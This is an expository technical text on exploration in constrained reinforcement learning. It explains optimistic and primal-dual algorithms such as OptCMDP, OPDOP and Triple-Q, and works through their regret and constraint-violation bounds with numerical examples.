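Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.4, and another gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The agent tries each once, and the second happens to give 0. If the agent always picks the action with the higher observed average, it takes the first action forever and earns 0.2 less per episode on average than it could. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) call this premature exploitation in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Occasionally acting at random would fix this example, but they note that it can take exponentially long in others. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, an agent that chooses at random reaches it about once in a million episodes.

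An optimistic agent assumes that each uncertain quantity is as favourable as the data reasonably allow. Suppose it adds a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ to the average reward of an action it has taken $n$ times. The error in an average of $n$ independent observations typically shrinks at this rate. After its unlucky trial, the second action scores $0+1=1$. The first scores $0.4+1/\sqrt n$, which drops below 1 once the agent has taken it three times, so the agent tries the second again.

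In an MDP the agent must also be optimistic about where its actions lead. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the standard algorithm, UCRL. Before each episode, the agent builds a confidence set of transition models that are plausible given its data. It finds the model in this set that allows the highest expected reward and follows the best policy for that model. For a state and action with $n$ visits, the set includes every next-state distribution within $L_1$ distance $4\sqrt{S\log(SAHK/\delta)/n}$ of the observed frequencies. The true model lies in all these sets simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$.

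These sets are very cautious. Two distributions are at most 2 apart, so a set with a radius above 2 excludes no distribution. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 1,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the radius stays above 2 until an action has 664 visits.

UCBVI, an algorithm by Azar and colleagues, avoids searching over models by planning with the observed frequencies and adding a bonus proportional to $H/\sqrt n$ to each reward. The bonus includes the factor $H$ because a mistake about the next state can affect all the reward in the rest of the episode. The agent then uses ordinary backward induction, capping every value at $H$, the maximum total reward in an episode. This takes about as much computation per episode as solving a known MDP. The analysis also requires less data, because it bounds the error in one number, the value of the next state, instead of the errors in $S$ separate probabilities.

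Regret grows like $\sqrt K$ in both cases, for the same reason. The optimistic value of the chosen policy is at least the true value of the best policy, so the regret of an episode is at most the gap between the chosen policy's optimistic and true values. This gap comes only from errors in the estimates for the states and actions that the policy visits, and following the policy produces data about them. An action that the agent takes $n$ times adds at most about $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n$ to the total, which is less than $2\sqrt n$.

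No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that an optimistic algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound for any number of episodes.

### When the utility is unknown too

With a constraint, the agent must also decide which policies to consider. Efroni and colleagues require that the best constrained policy $\pi^*$ be a candidate in every episode, and that the estimated reward of every policy be at least its true reward. The highest estimated reward among the candidates is then at least $V_r^{\pi^*}$, so the argument about disappointment still holds.

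The agent can meet the first requirement by being optimistic about the utility as well, so that every policy that truly meets the constraint also appears to meet it. Plain averages don't guarantee this. Suppose careful driving succeeds nine times in ten, fast driving never succeeds, and the threshold is 0.6. If the first careful trip fails, both averages are 0 and the linear program has no solution. The optimistic program has a solution whenever the confidence sets are correct and some policy truly meets the constraint. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same argument to show that an optimistic estimate of the Slater margin is never below the true $\rho$.

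But optimism also allows policies that break the constraint. The agent picks the candidate with the highest estimated reward, and policies often earn a high reward by breaking the constraint. Violations are therefore systematic, and they stop only as the data rule out those policies. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), which studies agents that must also estimate the threshold, describes optimism as suitable when some risk is acceptable for faster learning, as in loosely constrained resource allocation. For stricter applications, Liu, Zhou and colleagues estimate the utility pessimistically, which keeps unsafe policies out.

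### The shortfall in the two-action example

Suppose that in the two-action example the agent knows the rewards (1 for fast, 0.4 for careful) but not the utilities (0 for fast, 1 for careful). The threshold is still 0.6. The agent caps its utility estimates at 1 and, after $n$ plays of fast, adds a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ to the observed average utility of fast.

The estimate for careful is always 1, because of the cap. The average for fast is 0, so its estimate is $1/\sqrt n$. If the agent plays careful with probability $p$, it expects a utility of $p+(1-p)/\sqrt n$. Fast pays more, so the agent chooses the smallest $p$ that brings this to 0.6:

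$$p_n=\frac{0.6-1/\sqrt n}{1-1/\sqrt n},$$

once this is positive. Until it has played fast three times, the agent always plays fast. From then on, the true expected utility is $p_n$, which falls short of the threshold by $0.6-p_n=0.4/(\sqrt n-1)$.

| Plays of fast so far | Estimated utility of fast | Probability of careful | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
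| 25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.596 | 0.004 |

An estimate of 0.5 for fast is reasonable even after four observations of 0, because the agent cannot yet rule that value out. If fast had a utility of 1 half the time, four zeros in a row would still occur with probability 1/16.

After $n$ plays of fast, the agent plays fast again with probability $0.4/(1-1/\sqrt n)$, so it waits $(1-1/\sqrt n)/0.4$ episodes on average until the next one. Multiplying this wait by the shortfall per episode gives exactly $1/\sqrt n$. The total violation is therefore 0.6 for each of the first three episodes, plus $1/\sqrt3+1/\sqrt4+1/\sqrt5+\dots$. After $N$ plays of fast, this total is a little under $2\sqrt N$.

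In the long run the agent plays fast in about 40 per cent of episodes, so the total violation is about $2\sqrt{0.4K}\approx1.26\sqrt K$, or about 13 after 100 episodes and 127 after 10,000. The weak and strong violations are equal because every episode falls short of the constraint, so no episode has a surplus to offset the shortfall in others.

The agent's regret is negative because each unit of shortfall adds 0.6 of reward. After 10,000 episodes, the agent has collected about 76 more reward than $\pi^*$ would have.

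### OptCMDP step by step

Efroni and colleagues turn this idea into OptCMDP, an algorithm for any CMDP with finitely many states and actions. Before each episode, the agent counts how often it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, written $n_h(s,a)$. It also computes the average reward $\bar r_h(s,a)$, the average utility $\bar g_h(s,a)$ and the observed transition frequencies $\bar P_h(s'\mid s,a)$.

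The agent then builds its confidence set. For the reward and utility it needs only the favourable ends of the ranges,

$$\tilde r_h=\bar r_h+\beta_h,\qquad \tilde g_h=\bar g_h+\beta_h,\qquad \beta_h(s,a)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. For the transitions it keeps a whole range, because no single end is favourable for every policy. Each probability may differ from the observed frequency by at most

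$$\beta^P_h(s,a,s')\approx\sqrt{\frac{\bar P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(1-\bar P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big)}{n_h(s,a)}}+\frac{1}{n_h(s,a)}.$$

If 20 out of 100 tries led to $s'$, for instance, the true probability may be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25.

Next the agent looks for the policy and the plausible transition model that together give the highest estimated reward, subject to an estimated utility of at least $b$. The planner's linear program can't be used directly because its flow equations multiply the transition probabilities by the occupancy measure, and both are now unknown. An earlier algorithm, UCRL-CMDP, keeps this product, but according to *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the resulting non-linear program is computationally inefficient even for moderate problems.

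OptCMDP makes the product itself the variable. Let $z_h(s,a,s')$ be the probability that the agent is in $s$ at step $h$, takes $a$ and moves to $s'$. The extended linear program is

$$\max_{z\ge0}\sum_{h,s,a,s'}z_h(s,a,s')\,\tilde r_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{h,s,a,s'}z_h(s,a,s')\,\tilde g_h(s,a)\ge b,$$

together with the flow equations, which now say that the probability of arriving in a state equals the probability of leaving it:

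$$\sum_{x,u}z_{h-1}(x,u,s)=\sum_{a,y}z_h(s,a,y)\quad\text{for } h=2,\dots,H.$$

Here $x$ and $u$ are the state and action at the previous step. As before, the first step must begin in $s_1$. The confidence ranges also become linear constraints:

$$(\bar P_h-\beta^P_h)\sum_{y}z_h(s,a,y)\;\le\; z_h(s,a,s')\;\le\;(\bar P_h+\beta^P_h)\sum_{y}z_h(s,a,y).$$

The sum over $y$ is the probability of being in $s$ and taking $a$, so these inequalities keep the implied transition probability within its range. These sums form an occupancy measure, so the agent recovers its policy by dividing them as in the planner's program.

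It then follows this policy for all $H$ steps, adds the new observations to its records and solves a new program for the next episode.

### OptCMDP-bonus

The second algorithm, OptCMDP-bonus, applies the idea of UCBVI to a constrained problem. The agent plans with the observed transition frequencies as if they were correct, and makes up for their errors with a larger bonus on both the reward and the utility:

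$$B_h(s,a)=\beta_h(s,a)+H\sum_{s'}\beta^P_h(s,a,s').$$

The second term covers the worst case, in which every error in the transition probabilities moves the agent from a state worth $H$ to a state worth $0$. With a single transition model, the agent can return to the planner's original linear program, whose variables are the probabilities $q_h(s,a)$.

Efroni and colleagues calculate that these bonuses can make the estimated totals for an episode overshoot by an amount of order $\sqrt S H^2$. With $S = 10$ states and $H = 20$ steps, this is about 1,265, although the true total is at most 20. A policy that passes through one little-known state can then appear to satisfy any threshold.

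UCBVI prevents this by capping the values at $H$ during backward induction. A linear program over occupancy measures has no per-state values to cap, and the agent cannot use backward induction instead when there is a constraint. Efroni and colleagues left open whether any efficient algorithm can plan with capped values under a constraint.

The guarantee for OptCMDP-bonus is therefore much weaker. Both bounds have the same term that grows with $\sqrt K$, but each also has a term that does not depend on $K$. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, this term is about 370,000 for OptCMDP and 13 billion for OptCMDP-bonus. An episode can fall short by at most 20, so 13 billion exceeds any possible total violation for more than 600 million episodes. This is a worst-case bound, and the algorithm may do far better in practice.

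### Why regret and violation grow like √K

Let $\tilde V^k_r$ and $\tilde V^k_g$ be the totals that OptCMDP's program predicts for the policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. With high probability, the true model lies in every confidence set. In that case $\pi^*$ is always a candidate, so $\tilde V^k_r\ge V_r^{\pi^*}$. The program also enforces $\tilde V^k_g\ge b$. Subtracting the true values of $\pi_k$ gives

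$$V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\le\tilde V^k_r-V_r^{\pi_k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad b-V_g^{\pi_k}\le\tilde V^k_g-V_g^{\pi_k}.$$

The right side of both inequalities is the prediction error for the policy the agent followed. Each inequality holds in every episode, so we can set negative terms to zero before adding, and the bounds therefore cover strong regret and strong violation. The bounds also contain no Slater margin. OptCMDP needs only some policy that meets the constraint, even if none exceeds its threshold.

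It remains to add up the prediction errors. Let $m$ be the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. A visit to a state and action with count $n$ adds an error of at most about $1/\sqrt n$ for the reward or utility, and $H\sqrt{m/n}$ for the transitions. As in the two-action example, a combination of state, action and step that the agent visits $n$ times contributes at most $2\sqrt n$ times the constant factor. There are $SAH$ combinations and $KH$ visits in all. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and then the sum of the $1/\sqrt n$ terms is about $2\sqrt{SAH^2K}$. Multiplying by $H\sqrt m$ gives a bound of order

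$$H^2\sqrt{SAmK}.$$

Liu, Zhou and colleagues restate the bound as $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, up to logarithms, for both regret and violation and for both algorithms. This is looser than necessary by a factor of $\sqrt S$. An action can lead to at most $S$ next states, so the calculation above gives $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$. The bounds differ because Efroni and colleagues omit the factor $A$ when they state their theorem, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues put it back by using $S^2A$ as an upper limit on $m$.

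With either bound, the guarantee becomes useful only after many episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, the restated bound drops below the trivial limit of $HK$ after 1.6 million episodes, the tighter one after 160,000, and the best reward-only bound after 800. Much of this gap came from the analysis rather than the constraint. A newer algorithm by Liu, Li and Yang has a regret bound with a leading term of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, the same as without a constraint, although other terms depend on how the user sets the algorithm's parameters.

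### The cost of a linear program in every episode

OptCMDP's program has about $S^2AH$ variables and a similar number of constraints. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 8,000 variables, compared with 800 for OptCMDP-bonus, and a standard solver can handle either. With 1,000 states, OptCMDP has 80 million variables and OptCMDP-bonus has 80,000, and the agent has to solve the program before every episode. A reward-only agent needs only one pass of backward induction, and Azar and colleagues note that it can skip that pass until it has gathered enough new data.

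One of the two algorithms solves a linear program that grows with the square of the number of states, while the other solves a smaller program but has a guarantee with a much larger constant. Efroni and colleagues expect even the smaller program to take too much computation to be practical when there are very many states. Their paper also offers dual methods that need no linear program, but proves only weak bounds for them, in which surpluses may offset shortfalls. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) has since proved a strong violation bound of order $\sqrt K$ for a method with dual updates.

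## Adjusting the policy and the multiplier together

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary MDP with the single reward $r+\lambda g$, which backward induction can solve. An agent can therefore avoid the linear program if it can find a suitable $\lambda$ while it learns. Primal-dual algorithms treat this as a game in which one player picks the policy to maximise the Lagrangian $V_r^\pi+\lambda(V_g^\pi-b)$ and the other picks $\lambda$ to minimise it. $\lambda$ rises when utility falls short of the threshold, which gives utility more weight in the combined reward, and falls when there is a surplus.

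### OptDual-CMDP: solve an MDP, then move the multiplier

The closest relative of OptCMDP in this family is OptDual-CMDP, also by Efroni and colleagues. It uses the same optimistic estimates $\tilde r$ and $\tilde g$ and the same ranges of plausible transition probabilities. Before episode $k$, the agent finds the policy and the plausible model that together give the highest total of $\tilde r+\lambda_k\tilde g$. There is no constraint in this problem, so the agent can work backwards from step $H$:

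$$Q_h(s,a)=\tilde r_h(s,a)+\lambda_k\tilde g_h(s,a)+\max_{P'}\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a').$$

The maximum over $P'$ is easy to compute. The agent moves as much probability as the ranges allow towards the next states with the highest values. It then updates the multiplier, which starts at 0:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(b-\tilde V_g^k)\big]_+ .$$

Here $\tilde V_g^k$ is the utility that the optimistic model predicts for the new policy, and $\eta$ is a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$.

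In the two-action example with 10,000 episodes, the paper's formula gives $\eta=0.006$. Suppose for now that the agent knows the rewards and utilities. It plays fast whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.6, and each fast episode raises $\lambda$ by 0.0036, so it plays fast in the first 167 episodes. After that, $\lambda$ stays close to 0.6 and the agent plays fast in about 40 per cent of episodes.

Each update changes $\lambda$ by $\eta$ times a shortfall or a surplus, so $\lambda/\eta$ is a running total of the violation. At the end this total, which is the weak violation, is about $0.6/0.006=100$, or $\sqrt K$. The strong violation is about 2,460, because the agent plays fast about 4,100 times and falls 0.6 short each time.

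If the agent doesn't know the utilities, the multiplier responds only to the estimated shortfall. With the bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ used earlier, the estimates for fast are too high by about 130 in total, and the weak violation grows to about 230. The optimistic linear program had a total of about 127 in the same problem, and its weak and strong violations were equal.

### OptPrimalDual-CMDP: one small step on the policy

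OptDual-CMDP solves a whole MDP for a multiplier that will change before the next episode. OptPrimalDual-CMDP only improves the current policy a little. It evaluates the policy twice, once for the reward and once for the utility, using the observed transition frequencies and an exploration bonus. It then combines the results into $Q^k=Q_r^k+\lambda_kQ_g^k$ and updates the policy:

$$\pi_h^{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{\alpha Q_h^k(s,a)}\;\pi_h^{k}(a\mid s).$$

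The symbol $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results to add to 1 in each state. The update is a mirror-descent step. It maximises the average of $Q^k$ under the new policy, minus $1/\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy is from the old one. A small $\alpha$ keeps the new policy close to the old one.

In the two-action example, let $p$ be the probability of careful. Each update adds $\alpha(\lambda-0.6)$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $\alpha=\eta=0.5$ and the initial values are $p=0.5$ and $\lambda=0$, the first update gives $p=0.426$ and $\lambda=0.05$, and the second gives $p=0.360$ and $\lambda=0.137$. The agent chooses fast more often at first, and $p$ starts to rise only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6.

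Evaluating a fixed policy also removes the difficulty that weakened OptCMDP-bonus, because it gives a value for every state and the agent can cap each value at the largest total still possible.

The multiplier must stay within a range $[0,\Lambda]$. If it had no upper limit, $Q^k$ could grow indefinitely, and a single step could then change the policy drastically. But $\Lambda$ must be large enough to discourage constraint violations, as the proof of the guarantee shows.

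### From two regrets to a bound on the violation

The proof bounds how much each player loses compared with a fixed choice, then adds the two bounds. Let $\tilde V_r^k$ and $\tilde V_g^k$ be the agent's optimistic estimates for its policy in episode $k$. On the policy side, the comparison is with the best constrained policy $\pi^*$, which has no shortfall, so its Lagrangian is at least $V_r^{\pi^*}$ at any multiplier. This gives

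$$\sum_{k}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-\tilde V_r^k\big)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big(b-\tilde V_g^k\big)\le R_\pi .$$

For OptDual-CMDP, $R_\pi$ is zero because the chosen policy has the highest optimistic score at $\lambda_k$. For OptPrimalDual-CMDP, $R_\pi$ is at most $H^2(1+\Lambda)\sqrt{2K\log A}$. In any one state, the loss from updating the policy in small steps is at most $\frac{\log A}{\alpha}+\frac{\alpha M^2K}{2}$, where $M=H(1+\Lambda)$ is the largest possible value of $Q^k$. Choosing $\alpha$ to minimise this bound and summing over the $H$ steps of an episode gives the bound on $R_\pi$.

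On the multiplier side, the comparison is with any fixed $\lambda$ in the range. Each update changes the squared distance between $\lambda_k$ and $\lambda$. Adding these changes over all episodes gives

$$\sum_k(\lambda-\lambda_k)\big(b-\tilde V_g^k\big)\le\frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta H^2K}{2},$$

which is of order $\sqrt K$ when $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$. When the two inequalities are added, the terms with $\lambda_k$ cancel. Replacing the estimates with true values adds the prediction errors, which are again of order $\sqrt K$. The result is a single inequality for every fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and $\Lambda$:

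$$\sum_k\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big)+\lambda\sum_k\big(b-V_g^{\pi_k}\big)\le B .$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ in the inequality bounds the regret. Bounding the violation is harder, because a large negative regret could offset it. An agent that always plays fast in the two-action example has a regret of $-0.36K$ and a violation of $0.6K$. With $\lambda=0.6$ the left side is zero for every $K$, so the inequality does not rule out this agent. With $\lambda=1.2$ the left side is $0.36K$, which eventually exceeds any bound of order $\sqrt K$.

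Strong duality extends this argument to every CMDP. The average of the occupancy measures of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ belongs to some policy, and no policy has a Lagrangian above $V_r^{\pi^*}$ at the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. So if the agent has a total shortfall, its regret is at least $-\lambda^*$ times that shortfall. Substituting this into the inequality with $\lambda=\Lambda$ gives

$$(\Lambda-\lambda^*)\times\text{Weak violation}(K)\le B .$$

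If $\Lambda$ is at least $2\lambda^*$, the weak violation is at most $2B/\Lambda$. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the same averaging step to bound weak violation when the agent must also learn a compact description of the transitions.

Efroni and colleagues leave a small gap here. Their theorem needs $\Lambda\ge2\lambda^*$, but they set $\Lambda$ to the reward that a policy with slack gives up, divided by its slack. This guarantees only $\Lambda\ge\lambda^*$, and in the two-action example $\Lambda=\lambda^*=0.6$. Doubling $\Lambda$ closes the gap and changes only the constants.

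### What the Slater margin costs

Since $\lambda^*$ is at most $H/\rho$, the agent can set $\Lambda=2H/\rho$. To do so, it must know the Slater margin $\rho$ or a positive lower bound on it, which OptCMDP does not require.

The regret bound for each dual method has one term for learning the environment and another for the game. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learning term is $H^2\sqrt{SAmK}$, as for OptCMDP, where $m$ is the largest number of next states. The game adds $\Lambda H\sqrt K$ for OptDual-CMDP and $(1+\Lambda)H^2\sqrt K$ for OptPrimalDual-CMDP. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $m=10$, the learning term is $8{,}000\sqrt K$. If $\rho=1$, then $\Lambda=40$, and the game adds $800\sqrt K$ for OptDual-CMDP and $16{,}400\sqrt K$ for OptPrimalDual-CMDP. If $\rho=0.1$, these terms grow to $8{,}000\sqrt K$ and about $160{,}000\sqrt K$. OptPrimalDual-CMDP's policy updates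 take less computation, but its guarantee is more sensitive to a small margin $\rho$.

### Why surpluses can still cancel shortfalls

These bounds cover only weak regret and weak violation, because the proof compares the multiplier with one fixed $\lambda$ for the whole run. This $\lambda$ multiplies the sum of all shortfalls and surpluses. Counting only the shortfalls would require a comparison value that equals $\Lambda$ in episodes that fall short and 0 in the others. The bound on the multiplier's loss does not cover a comparison value that changes between episodes.

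OptDual-CMDP shows that better bookkeeping alone would not fix this. Its weak violation is about $\sqrt K$, but its strong violation grows by 0.24 per episode throughout learning. Efroni and colleagues also believe that the limitation is not an artefact of their analysis, and trace it to the known convergence guarantees for this kind of multiplier update. Other versions of the approach do have strong guarantees, including the method in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024).

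### OPDOP: when there are too many states to count

The methods described so far keep separate statistics for every state. This does not work when the state is, for example, a position and a velocity, because the agent may never visit exactly the same state twice. Ding and colleagues designed OPDOP (Optimistic Primal-Dual Proximal Policy Optimization) for problems in which a few unknown numbers determine all the transitions.

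They assume that the agent knows two feature maps, $\psi$ and $\varphi$, such that

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\psi(s,a,s')^\top\theta_h,\qquad r_h(s,a)=\varphi(s,a)^\top\theta_{r,h},\qquad g_h(s,a)=\varphi(s,a)^\top\theta_{g,h}.$$

The agent only has to learn the vectors $\theta_h$, $\theta_{r,h}$ and $\theta_{g,h}$, each of which has at most $D$ entries. For instance, an engineer may have five imperfect simulators of a robot, and the true transition probabilities may be a weighted average of theirs. Then $\psi(s,a,s')$ lists the probability of $s'$ under each simulator, and $\theta_h$ holds the five unknown weights, however many states there are. The theorem's guarantee applies only if some weighting of the simulators reproduces the real robot's transition probabilities exactly.

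**The two updates.** Before each episode, the agent mixes its previous policy with a little uniform randomness and takes a mirror-descent step:

$$\tilde\pi_h^{k-1}=(1-\theta)\,\pi_h^{k-1}+\frac{\theta}{A},\qquad \pi_h^k(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_h^{k-1}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\alpha\big(Q_{r,h}^{k-1}+\lambda_{k-1}Q_{g,h}^{k-1}\big)(s,a)\Big).$$

The mixing weight is $\theta=1/K$. It stops any action's probability from getting so close to zero that the policy would take very long to return to it, and it keeps the divergences in the proof finite. The multiplier moves by the estimated shortfall and stays within its range:

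$$\lambda_k=\text{Proj}_{[0,\,2H/\rho]}\Big(\lambda_{k-1}+\eta\,\big(b-V_g^{k-1}\big)\Big),\qquad \eta=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

Here $\text{Proj}$ replaces a value outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. The policy's step size is $\alpha=\sqrt{\log A}/(H^2\sqrt K)$. (The theorem as printed has $K$ in place of $\sqrt K$, but the proof uses the square root.)

**Evaluating the policy.** The agent estimates $Q_r$ and $Q_g$ by least squares, working back from step $H$. Suppose it already has an estimate $V_{h+1}$ of the value of each next state. Under the linear assumption, the expected next value is

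$$\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h,\qquad \phi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\psi(s,a,s')\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

In the simulator example, $\phi(s,a)$ lists the average next value that each simulator predicts. The agent chooses the weights that bring the combined prediction closest to the estimated values of the states it reached, with a small penalty on large weights. A separate regression on $\varphi$ estimates the immediate reward or utility.

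Each regression also provides an exploration bonus. For the next value it is

$$\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top M^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad M=I+\sum_{\text{past visits}}\phi\,\phi^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ is of order $H\sqrt D$, up to logarithms. The bonus is small if earlier visits had similar features, even if the agent has never seen this particular state. If every state and action has its own feature of length 1, the formula reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ visits, much like the bonuses based on counts. The agent adds the two estimates and their bonuses, then limits the total to between 0 and the number of steps left.

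**The guarantee.** With high probability, regret and weak violation are both of order

$$D\,H^{2.5}\sqrt T=D\,H^3\sqrt K ,$$

up to logarithms, where $T=KH$ is the total number of steps. The bound does not contain the number of states, which may be infinite. With five features and 20 steps, it is $40{,}000\sqrt K$, leaving out constants. This falls below the trivial limit of $20K$ after four million episodes.

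The factor $D$ comes from the regressions, and the factor $H^{2.5}$ comes from the game. According to Ding and colleagues, reward-only bounds under comparable assumptions are smaller by a factor of $H$. They describe the remaining factors in their theorem as absolute constants, but the proof includes a term proportional to $(1+\Lambda)^2$. When the Slater margin $\rho$ is small, this term grows like $1/\rho^2$, so halving $\rho$ roughly quadruples it.

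The linear version is a poor choice for a problem with few states because it needs a feature for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 400 features for 10 states and 4 actions. Ding and colleagues therefore also analyse a version that evaluates policies from visit counts. Its bound is $S\sqrt{AH^5T}$. In the same example with 20 steps, this is $160{,}000\sqrt K$, compared with $3.2$ million $\sqrt K$ for the linear version.

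In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove a reward-only regret bound of order $\sqrt{D^3H^3T}$. They use a different linear assumption, and neither assumption implies the other, so the gap between the bounds does not measure how much a constraint increases regret. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) achieve regret of order $\sqrt K$ for linear CMDPs with no violation in any episode, using an amount of computation that does not depend on the number of states.

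### Triple-Q: learning without a transition model

An agent can also use a model-free method, which learns Q-values directly from experience without estimating where actions lead. According to Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, earlier model-free methods with performance guarantees for CMDPs needed a simulator. The paper's algorithm, Triple-Q, needs only ordinary episodes.

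The name refers to three quantities: a Q-table for the reward, a Q-table for the utility, and a virtual queue $Z$ that acts as the multiplier. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q_{r,h}(s,a)+\frac{Z}{K^{0.2}}\,Q_{g,h}(s,a).$$

Both tables start at $H$, the highest possible total, which encourages the agent to try every action. After each step, the agent moves the reward entry for the previous state and action towards a new target:

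$$Q_{r,h}(s,a)\leftarrow(1-w_t)\,Q_{r,h}(s,a)+w_t\big(r_h(s,a)+Q_{r,h+1}(s',a')+\text{bonus}\big),$$

and does the same for the utility. Here $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state, as in the standard algorithm SARSA. Ordinary Q-learning would use the largest entry for $s'$ instead. That would be wrong here, since the action with the highest combined score may have neither the highest reward nor the highest utility.

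**Two speeds.** The Q-tables change at every step, but the queue changes only once per frame, a block of $K^{0.6}$ episodes. If the multiplier changed too often, the Q-values would have no time to adapt to it. If it changed too rarely, the agent would spend too long with a poor one. At the end of a frame the update is

$$Z\leftarrow\big[Z+b+\kappa-\bar g\,\big]_+,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average estimated utility per episode in that frame and $\kappa$ is a safety allowance. Wei and colleagues compare $b+\kappa$ to jobs that arrive at a queue and $\bar g$ to jobs that leave it. $Z$ is then the backlog.

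With 100,000 episodes, there are 100 frames of 1,000 episodes each. The agent resets its visit counts at the start of every frame, because a new multiplier changes the policy and therefore the values the agent must learn. The weight on new data also falls more slowly than in a plain average. After 100 visits within a frame, it is 0.1 rather than 0.01. Between frames, the agent adds an extra bonus to the reward table so that the combined score remains optimistic when $Z$ changes.

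**Where $K^{4/5}$ comes from.** The regret bound is of order $\frac1\rho H^4\sqrt{SA}\,K^{4/5}$, where $K$ counts episodes, not steps. Three sources of loss grow at this rate:

- Aiming for $b+\kappa$ instead of $b$ costs at most $H\kappa/\rho$ per episode. Since $\kappa$ is proportional to $K^{-0.2}$, the total is of order $K^{0.8}$.
- Errors in the Q-values add up to order $K^{0.4}$ within a frame, and there are $K^{0.4}$ frames.
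- The changing queue adds a loss of order $K/K^{0.2}$.

Longer frames would reduce the total error from restarting the estimates, but the multiplier would adapt more slowly. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model-free algorithm could do better.

**What "zero violation" means.** Adding up the queue updates gives

$$\sum_k\big(b-V_g^{\pi_k}\big)\le-K\kappa+K^{0.6}Z_{\text{end}}+\text{estimation errors}.$$

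If $K$ is large enough, the allowance $K\kappa$ outweighs the other terms and the total is at most zero, both in expectation and with high probability, but this bounds only the weak violation.

The theorem also requires a very large $K$. The allowance must be at most half the Slater margin, and it is

$$\kappa=\frac{8\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}}{K^{0.2}},\qquad \iota=128\log\big(\sqrt{2SAH}\,K\big).$$

Even in the two-action example, with one state, one step and $\rho=0.4$, this takes about $10^{39}$ episodes. $K$ must also be at least $e^{1/\rho}$, so that the logarithmic factor in $\kappa$ outweighs the effect of a small margin on the queue length. This bound is 13 episodes for $\rho=0.4$, but more than $10^{43}$ for $\rho=0.01$.

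Triple-Q has one practical advantage over OPDOP. As *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) notes, Triple-Q requires only $H$, $A$, $S$ and $K$ to be known. The Slater margin determines when the guarantee starts to apply, but the agent does not use it to choose its settings.

Wei and colleagues tested Triple-Q on a grid where the agent must reach a destination and may hit obstacles at most six times per episode on average. Averaged over five trials, Triple-Q took about 20,000 episodes to learn a good policy that met this limit. The theorem does not explain this result, because with so few episodes its value of $\kappa$ would raise the threshold above any achievable utility.

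They also replaced the tables with neural networks for a navigation task with an expected cost limit of 15. This version took about 0.45 million training steps to learn a safe policy with a high reward, compared with 4.5 million for WCSAC, an existing neural-network method. The comparison covers only one task and one other method.

The agent can obtain a single final policy by drawing one of its $K$ policies at random before each episode, but storing them all takes a lot of memory. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest freezing the two Q-tables and continuing to update only the queue. In the grid experiment, this performed about as well as continued learning, but they do not prove that it always does.

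### Computation per episode

The table compares the main work per episode for 4 actions, 20 steps and any number of possible next states.

| Method | Main work | 10 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Linear program: variables | 8,000 | 80 million |
| OptCMDP-bonus | Linear program: variables | 800 | 80,000 |
| OptDual-CMDP | Two backward passes: transition terms | 16,000 | 160 million |
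| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Two backward passes: transition terms | 16,000 | 160 million |
| OPDOP with 5 features | Regression: order of operations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Triple-Q | Q-table updates | 40 | 40 |

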